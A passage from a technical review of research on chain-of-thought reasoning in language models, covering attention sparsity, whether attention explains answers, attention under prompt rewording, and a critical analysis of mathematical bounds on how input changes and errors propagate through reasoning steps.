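Wen, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention*, studied a different effect of chain-of-thought: training on written steps can concentrate each head's attention on fewer tokens. They used the parity problem, in which a model receives a row of zeros and ones and must determine whether the number of ones at certain secret positions is odd. The model has to learn the positions from examples.

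If the row is 1, 0, 1, 1, 0 and the secret positions are the first, third and fourth, those positions contain three ones, so the answer is 1, for odd. A training example without steps contains only the row and the answer, while one with steps also contains the running result after each secret position (1, then 0, then 1). The coin questions involve the same calculation, since a coin ends up turned over only after an odd number of flips.

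The proofs cover a simplified version of the transformer, the design behind current language models. A single layer can represent the answer without any reasoning steps. But if memory and passes over the data are limited, the number of examples needed to learn it without steps grows exponentially with the number of secret positions. With steps, the number of examples needed grows only about as fast as the length of the row.

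When there are two or more secret positions, no single position predicts the final answer, so training on answers alone gives little indication of where to attend. By contrast, each running result depends only on the previous result and one new position. That position stands out, and training strengthens attention to it until it receives nearly all the weight.

Experiments with ordinary small transformers agreed with the theory. On rows of 20 with six secret positions, models trained with written steps reached perfect accuracy after five passes over the data. Most models trained without steps also reached it when they saw the same 10,000 examples up to 1,000 times. In a similar run without steps, on 50,000 examples, attention became sparse as the model learned the task. Sparse attention therefore accompanied success on this problem, and models learned much faster with written steps.

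Wen and colleagues measured sparsity as the entropy of the attention weights divided by its highest possible value. Lower scores mean sparser attention: four equal weights score 1, while weights of 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score about 0.12. They gave Qwen2 7B problems from GSM8K, followed by either a full solution or the answer alone. Attention was sparser with the full solution, and sparser still in Qwen2-Math 7B, a version further trained on mathematical text that included written reasoning.

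A difference in text length weakens the first of these comparisons. For each head, the measure takes the lowest score at any position in the text. Both texts begin with the same question, so adding a solution mostly adds positions where a low score could occur. The comparison between the two models avoids this problem by using the same text for both, but the models differed in more than their exposure to written steps.

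Sparser attention is not necessarily steadier across wordings. A head could put nearly all its weight on "not" in one wording and on "but" in another. In the parity proof, the secret positions never change, so the model can learn where to attend without learning what makes a token relevant. Rewording often moves the important words, and sharp attention to their old positions would then be a disadvantage.

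Studies of reasoning models disagree on whether sparser attention is better. *Think Clearly* (Choi, Lee and colleagues, 2025) includes attention maps for two answers, and the wrong answer had the sparser attention. Chen and colleagues, however, described attention in wrong answers as diffuse. The two groups measured different parts of the response, and two maps are too few to establish a pattern.

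### Whether attention explains an answer

Jain and Wallace found that very different attention weights can produce the same output, which is the best-known argument against treating the weights as an explanation. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied in 2019 that whether the weights count as an explanation depends on how the term is defined, and that a fair test has to consider the whole model. Some later researchers take a cautious middle position. For example, *PSF-Med* (2026), a study of models that answer questions about medical images, treats attention as one signal among several.

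Zhang and colleagues found that reasoning models attend noticeably to the marker at the very start of the text, which has no content of its own. This is a known pattern in language models, called an attention sink, so a large attention weight doesn't necessarily mean that a token is important.

Averages can also hide what individual heads do. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) identified heads with different roles in Qwen3 8B. In some, each token attended mainly to itself. Others passed a newly derived fact on to later steps or copied it from one place to another. After a rewording, a rise in one head's attention to "not" could cancel out a fall in another's in the average. In the algebra example, attention averaged over all heads was mostly on nearby words, and only the single head's attention showed the likely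 source of the error.

Attention to the reasoning also doesn't prove that the answer depends on it. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) found that about 29% of attention at the final answer token went to the reasoning. The researchers compared real reasoning with a shuffled version and concluded that Qwen3 8B processed the content even when the reasoning made no meaningful difference to the answer. Testing for dependence requires intervening on the reasoning, as in the experiments described earlier.

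### Attention across rewordings

No study found for this report compares a model's attention to the same question in different wordings, with and without reasoning, but several make related comparisons.

*Where Do Prompt Perturbations Break Generation?* (2026) compares a model's attention on a clean prompt with its attention on an altered one. For each part of the output, it measures how much the model's attention has shifted to different parts of the input. *Attention is Case-Sensitive* (2026) changed only the letter case and found that attention moved towards words in capitals. If capitals alone can shift attention, a change of wording probably can too.

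*Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) did use rewordings, but of instructions to rate a text. It traced the connections inside the model that mattered most for the rating. In one test with Qwen2.5 7B, these connections overlapped by 74.9% between the original and reworded instructions, compared with 65–70% between two halves of the same data with no rewording. The new wording therefore changed the model's internal processing no more than a new sample of texts did.

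*PSF-Med* found that a model gave 41% less attention to the correct region of a medical image when rewording the question changed its answer than when its answers stayed the same. This links attention to answer consistency, but the attention was to the image, not to the words of the question.

To check whether longer prompts alone caused failures, Qi and colleagues also reworded the maths problems at greater length without adding constraints. Six models still solved 92.6% to 97.9% of the problems they had solved before, which the researchers call a negligible drop. But in five of the six, the loss from rewording alone was roughly half or more of the loss with constraints. The researchers reported no attention scores for these reworded problems, though they had most of the rest of what a direct test would need.

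Even a direct comparison could mislead if attention stayed the same regardless of the question's meaning. *Are Prompt-based Models Clueless?* (2022) found that the attention maps of RoBERTa, an older language model, barely changed between closely related inputs with different meanings and different right answers. *Text and Patterns* (2022) also found nearly identical attention when abstract symbols replaced some of the content of chain-of-thought exemplars. A test of claim (b) would therefore need some questions whose meaning changes, to confirm that the measure can detect a difference.

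## Mathematical models of how a wording change spreads through reasoning

Experiments show how often a rewording changes an answer, but only for the models and questions tested. A mathematical model could give a more general reason to expect reasoning to help. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) propose one in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*. They conclude from it that more reasoning steps reduce the effect of a change in the input, but that no number of steps removes the effect completely. Neither conclusion follows from the mathematics, though their experiments give the first some separate support.

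### Reasoning as a repeated step

The model represents the question as a list of numbers, $x$, and the current point in the reasoning as another list, $h$. The same function $f$ updates $h$ at every step:

$$h_k = f(h_{k-1}, x), \qquad h_0 = 0$$

The question enters at every step because a language model can access its prompt while it reasons. A rewording shifts $x$ to $x + \delta$. The resulting difference in $h$ after $k$ steps is $\varepsilon_k$, and double bars denote the size (norm) of a list of numbers.

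Wang and colleagues assume that $f$ is Lipschitz continuous, which means that its output can change by no more than fixed multiples of the changes in its inputs:

$$\lVert f(h_1, x_1) - f(h_2, x_2) \rVert \le \gamma \lVert h_1 - h_2 \rVert + C \lVert x_1 - x_2 \rVert$$

The constant $\gamma$ limits how much of a difference carries over from the previous step, and $C$ limits how much new difference the question adds at each step. Neither constant distinguishes between words in the question, so the model is relevant to claim (a) but not to claim (b).

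Both wordings start from $h_0 = 0$, so there is no difference before the first step. The limit then builds up as follows.

1. After one step, the difference is at most $C\lVert\delta\rVert$.
2. After two steps, it is at most $\gamma C\lVert\delta\rVert$ carried over plus $C\lVert\delta\rVert$ of fresh input, or $C(1 + \gamma)\lVert\delta\rVert$.
3. After three steps, it is at most $C(1 + \gamma + \gamma^2)\lVert\delta\rVert$.
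4. After $K$ steps, the sum is

$$\lVert \varepsilon_K \rVert \le C\,\frac{1 - \gamma^K}{1 - \gamma}\,\lVert \delta \rVert$$

With $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$, the multiplier of $\lVert\delta\rVert$ is 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three, and it approaches 2. The rule $f(h, x) = 0.5h + x$ produces exactly these values as the difference between the two states when a rewording shifts $x$ by 1. In this system, more reasoning makes the effect of the rewording larger.

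### Whether more steps shrink the effect

The bound that Wang and colleagues published has an extra term:

$$\lVert \varepsilon_K \rVert \le \left( A\gamma^K + \frac{C}{1-\gamma}(1 - \gamma^K) \right) \lVert \delta \rVert$$

Here $A$ is the largest possible ratio of $\lVert\varepsilon_1\rVert$ to $\lVert\delta\rVert$. They assume that $\gamma$ is below 1 and conclude that the bound falls as $K$ grows. The first term does fall, but the second rises. Rearranging the multiplier shows which one wins:

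$$\frac{C}{1-\gamma} + \left( A - \frac{C}{1-\gamma} \right)\gamma^K$$

As $K$ grows, $\gamma^K$ shrinks and the multiplier approaches $C/(1-\gamma)$. It falls towards that limit if $A$ is above it and rises towards it if $A$ is below it. The table uses $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

| | 1 step | 2 steps | 3 steps | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A = 1$ | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | 2 |
| $A = 5$ | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2.375 | 2 |

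Under the paper's definitions, only the first row is possible. Both wordings start from the same state, so the first step can create a difference of at most $C\lVert\delta\rVert$. This means $A \le C \le C/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound rises with every step.

The extra term comes from a slip in the proof. The proof starts with $\varepsilon_0$, the difference before the first step, and then replaces it with $\varepsilon_1$ without lowering the exponent from $K$ to $K-1$. The resulting upper bound is still valid but looser than necessary. The theorem is the same in the version Wang and colleagues published at the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations.

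The first conclusion could still hold if the initial difference $\varepsilon_0$ is not zero. It need not be zero, because a language model's internal state already depends on the wording by the time it has read the question. If $A$ measured that initial difference, the published formula would be correct, and the bound would fall whenever $A$ exceeded $C/(1-\gamma)$. A later theorem in the paper defines $A$ this way, but the paper does not show that the initial difference exceeds this threshold in real models.

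### Whether some effect always remains

Wang and colleagues base their second conclusion on the limit, $C/(1-\gamma)$, being above zero however long the reasoning gets. But an upper limit on an effect doesn't show that the effect exists. For example, the rule $f(h, x) = 0.5h + |x|$ also satisfies the Lipschitz condition with $C = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$. If a rewording changes $x$ from 1 to −1, the shift has size 2, and the bound allows the states to end up as much as 4 apart. Yet the states are identical at every step, because the rule uses only the absolute value of $x$.

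Wang and colleagues also use the bound to calculate how large a shift a model can tolerate. If the answer stays the same as long as the final state moves by no more than $R$, then no shift up to $R(1-\gamma)/C$ can change it, however long the reasoning continues. With $R = 1$ and the constants above, this threshold is 0.5, so a shift of 0.4 cannot change the answer, but a shift of 0.6 might. They, however, treat the threshold as the point beyond which a model cannot recover. Their example is a numerical problem rewritten as a coding problem, but that is a different question, which a good model should answer differently.

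### Experiments with different instruction prompts

The experiments are evidence whether or not the proof holds. Wang and colleagues tested four models on MATH, GPQA and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options per question. For each model and benchmark, they collected 11 to 29 instruction prompts from three automatic prompt-improvement methods, then ran every question once with each prompt. The questions never changed, so the results apply to changes in the instructions, not in the wording of the questions.

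Their measure, output fluctuation, is the entropy of the answers to one question, scaled by its highest possible value. If $M$ prompts produce the answers and a share $p_i$ of them give answer $i$, it is

$$\frac{-\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i}{\log_2 M}$$

Suppose 8 of 16 prompts lead to the answer 12 and the other 8 to 15. The entropy is 1 and $\log_2 16$ is 4, so the fluctuation is 0.25. It would be 0 if all the answers agreed and 1 if all 16 were different.

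| Model | Accuracy, MATH | Fluctuation, MATH | Fluctuation, MMLU-Pro | Fluctuation, GPQA | Fitted γ, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.2% | 0.475 | 0.622 | 0.509 | 0.662 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 45.8% | 0.366 | 0.350 | 0.467 | 0.476 |
| Llama 3.1 8B trained on R1's output | 64.8% | 0.158 | 0.292 | 0.371 | 0.879 |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning mode on | 77.2% | 0.097 | 0.162 | 0.214 | 0.754 |

On MATH, fluctuation fell from 0.475 to 0.097 as accuracy rose from 14.2% to 77.2%. More accurate models give the same answer more often anyway, as the Qwen3 comparison on GSM8K showed, so much of this fall may have nothing to do with reasoning itself.

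On GPQA, the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on R1's output was hardly more accurate than Llama 3.1 8B itself (28.5% compared with 26.6%), but its answers fluctuated less. The gap in fluctuation was smaller but remained when both models received the same prompts (0.404 compared with 0.470). This could be a gain in steadiness beyond the gain in accuracy, though some of it may be due to formatting. GPQA has four options, and with 20 prompts the highest fluctuation that four answers can produce is 0.463. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.467, so some of its outputs must have been none of the four letters. A model that follows the answer format more reliably would fluctuate less even if its choices among the four options were no steadier.

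To check that $\gamma$ is below 1, Wang and colleagues treated their bound as an exact equation and fitted $\gamma$ to the differences they measured. All 12 values were below 1, from 0.014 to 0.896. But a fitted value describes typical behaviour, while the $\gamma$ in the bound has to hold in the worst case. A lower fitted $\gamma$ also didn't mean a steadier model. Llama 3.1 8B had the lowest $\gamma$ of the four models on every benchmark, yet both newer reasoning models fluctuated less.

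The researchers then counted the reasoning steps with an automatic tool. Fluctuation generally fell as the number of steps rose, though single-step answers were also fairly steady, presumably because those questions were easy. In a second test, the researchers told the models to use a specific number of steps, from 1 to 16. The models did not always comply, so the researchers again counted the steps actually written. As this count rose, fluctuation fell at first and then levelled off.

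This agrees with both conclusions, but step count depends on the question and the model, and the main curves pool all the models and benchmarks. If the models that are less sensitive to rewording also write more steps, the pooled curve will slope downwards even if extra steps have no effect within any one model. A floor in the curve could come from a permanent effect of the prompt, but it could also have other causes, such as ambiguous questions or badly formatted answers. A cleaner test would compare short and long reasoning by the same model on the same reworded questions.

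### Vector norms and the choice of prompt

Wang and colleagues also worked out the two constants for linear attention, a simplified form of attention without the softmax function. Let $R_x$ and $R_h$ be the largest norms that the question and the state can have. With $\eta$ for the share of the old state that each step keeps and $c$ for a constant that depends on the training data, their limits are

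$$C \le \eta + cR_h^2 \qquad \gamma \le \sqrt{\eta^2 + 4c^2R_x^2R_h^2}$$

Larger norms therefore weaken the guarantee. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $c = 0.1$, the upper bound on the long-run multiplier $C/(1-\gamma)$ is about 1.3 when both norms are 1 and about 16 when both are 2. When both are 3, the upper bound on $\gamma$ exceeds 1, so there is no long-run guarantee. A weaker guarantee doesn't necessarily mean a larger effect, but it suggests measuring whether the effect grows with the norms.

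In the four language models, output fluctuation rose with the norm of the input (correlation 0.506) and, much less clearly, with the norm of the final hidden state (0.229). Both correlations pool models with different scales for these quantities, so differences between models could produce part of each.

The researchers used the result to choose prompts. For each question, they calculated both norms under every candidate prompt and picked the prompt with the smallest product. Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy on GPQA rose from 23.7% with the basic prompt to 32.3%, compared with 27.6% for the best rival method. Qwen3 8B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 42.3% to 49.2%. On MATH, the gains over the basic prompt were 0.4 and 0.2 points. Because the method produces one answer per question, the test measured only accuracy, not whether answers became steadier. The method also requires a full run with every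 candidate prompt. Taking the most common answer across all the prompts would require the same amount of computation, but the paper doesn't compare the two approaches.

### Choosing a token can erase or magnify a difference

A model that reasons in writing passes words from step to step, instead of the list of numbers used in the repeated map. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) shows why this difference matters by comparing written reasoning with latent reasoning, in which a model feeds its internal numbers straight into the next step without writing anything.

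At each written step, the model picks the token with the highest logit, so a disturbance too small to change that choice leaves the text unchanged. If a model writes "one flip" for both wordings of the Maybelle question, the text doesn't show whether one wording made those words slightly less probable. Zou and colleagues prove that if every disturbance is this small, the final token stays the same. This is true almost by definition, but it means that a rewording can have exactly zero effect on a written answer, contrary to the second conclusion of Wang and colleagues.

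In latent reasoning, nothing rounds the disturbance off. Zou and colleagues derive an expected squared error proportional to

$$\frac{1 - L^{2M}}{1 - L^2}$$

after $M$ steps, where $L$ is the Lipschitz constant of one step. They state this as an exact value, although a Lipschitz constant on its own gives only an upper limit. The results they cite fit the general idea. On GSM8K, written reasoning reached 42.9% and latent reasoning 34.1%. On ProsQA, a logic benchmark that rewards exploring several paths, latent reasoning did better, with 97.0% compared with 77.5%.

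Choosing the most likely token can also magnify a tiny difference. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models on the same prompts with 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, always choosing this way, so that only rounding errors differed. In one example, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%, so the model wrote "have" instead.

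One of the models was the R1-trained Llama 8B, which Wang and colleagues also used. Across the setups, the length of its response to a MATH-500 problem had an average standard deviation of about 4,000 tokens, while its accuracy varied by only 1.6 points. With more precise arithmetic, that standard deviation fell to about 146 tokens. The value of $\gamma$ fitted for this model on MATH was 0.879. In a smooth map with that $\gamma$, repeated rounding errors could never add up to more than about eight times the largest single error, so such a map cannot explain how rounding errors lead to a completely different chain of thought.

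Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026), in *Chaos in reason*, slightly shifted a prompt's embeddings and tracked the model's internal state as it generated text. The states diverged in sudden jumps rather than steadily, but stayed within a limited range. Attention and feed-forward layers amplified the disturbances, while normalisation and residual connections limited them. The jumps suggest that a single constant $\gamma$ describes the steps poorly, although a random shift in embeddings is not the same as a rewording. A rewording may, for example, have no effect for fifty tokens and then change a decisive word.

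### Errors in the steps of worked examples

In few-shot prompting, the exemplars can also introduce errors. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* (Cui, He and colleagues, 2024) studies a linear-attention model on a two-step task. Each exemplar has $d$ inputs, an intermediate result calculated from them and a final answer, which is the intermediate result plus random noise of variance $\sigma^2$. For a new case, the model predicts the intermediate result, then the final answer.

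When the model predicts the final answer, it can still see the original inputs. The best model divides its reliance between those inputs and its own intermediate result, and the share that goes to the intermediate result is

$$\frac{(d-1)\sigma^2 - 2}{(d-1)\sigma^2 + 2}$$

With seven inputs and a noise variance of 1, this is 4/8, so a mistake in the intermediate result moves the final answer about half as much as it would in a model that used only the previous step. Looking back at the question therefore helps to correct a bad step, but it also lets the question's wording affect the answer again, which is the role of $C$ in the repeated map. If a model relied only on "one flip", the original phrasing would no longer affect it, but it could not detect that the count was wrong.

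Cui and colleagues then added noise to the exemplars. They found that noise in the inputs or intermediate results did more harm than noise in the final answers, which had a negligible effect both in theory and in simulations. The theorem seems to understate the harm from wrong answers. Their formula for clean exemplars already includes an error term for random noise in the answers, and that term shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of exemplars. Extra noise in the answers should add error that shrinks at the same rate, but in the theorem it shrinks faster.

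Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile thoughts how large language models handle chain of thought perturbations*, gave 13 language models partial reasoning for the question at hand, inserted errors into it, and had the models continue. Arithmetic errors reduced the small models' accuracy by 50–60%. Errors in exemplars may matter less to a trained model, since the small Qwen3.5 model did just as well on ProverQA after researchers altered all eight of its exemplars.

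### Errors that fade, add up or multiply

Later theory has dropped the assumption that errors always fade. *On the Cost and Benefit of Chain of Thought* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) treats reasoning as a series of smaller questions. To work out 7 × 26, a model might answer 7 × 2 = 14, 10 × 14 = 140, 7 × 6 = 42 and 140 + 42 = 182. The paper splits the total error into the error the model would make on the last question if all the earlier steps were right, and the extra error caused by mistakes in those steps. If the model writes 7 × 2 = 15 but does the other steps correctly, it gets 192, so an error of 1 grows to 10.

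How fast the second part can grow depends on a number $r$, the product of two limits. One limits how strongly the model's answers respond to changes in the small questions, and the other limits how strongly each new question responds to what came before. In the main case, the growth factor after $K$ steps is

$$\frac{1 - r^{K-1}}{1 - r}$$

or $K - 1$ if $r$ is exactly 1. For ten steps, it is about 2 when $r = 0.5$, 9 when $r = 1$ and 511 when $r = 2$. Zhang and colleagues construct systems that reach these values, so no one can prove a lower limit that holds for every system. Language models need not behave like the worst case.

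Their theory compares a model's answers with correct ones instead of comparing answers across two wordings, but the arithmetic is the same. With $r = 0.5$, the factor rises from 1 to 1.5 to 1.75 as steps are added, like the bound derived above, and it never falls. The benefit of reasoning comes from the other part of the error, because the small questions are easier or more like the training data. On this account, reasoning makes answers steadier mainly by making them correct. Romanou and colleagues found that altered prompts lowered the quality of the written reasoning, and that reasoning protected accuracy mainly where its quality had not dropped, which also fits this account.

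Training can determine whether errors fade or grow. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *How Does Chain-of-Thought Supervision Teach Models to Reason?*, analysed a small attention model that learns to find the weights of an unknown linear rule by improving a guess step by step. The model trains on a few steps per task and is tested on longer runs. It continued correctly if it had seen enough training steps in total; otherwise its errors stayed bounded, added up or multiplied exponentially, depending on the conditions. For a rule with 100 unknown weights and 50 examples per task, the theory requires more than about 100 training tasks of three steps each. When tasks came with few examples, adding training steps initially made long reasoning worse. Ordinary softmax attention showed similar patterns.

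The model in *Limited Reasoning Space* (2026) adds new random errors at every step, so even a chain that starts perfectly can drift. Like the other models, it does not specify how fast an early error grows, a crucial rate that must be measured. According to *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026), no one has yet measured this rate while a language model generates text. A calculated worst-case limit cannot replace the measurement, as *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback* (2026) shows. Its limit was mathematically sound but did not predict where chaotic behaviour began, because it assumed the worst at every step.

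There is some indirect evidence on whether each step shrinks existing errors. If it did, an early error would have more time to fade than a late one and should do less harm. Von Recum and colleagues found the opposite in the experiments described earlier, where reasoning models recovered less reliably from early changes to their reasoning than from late ones.
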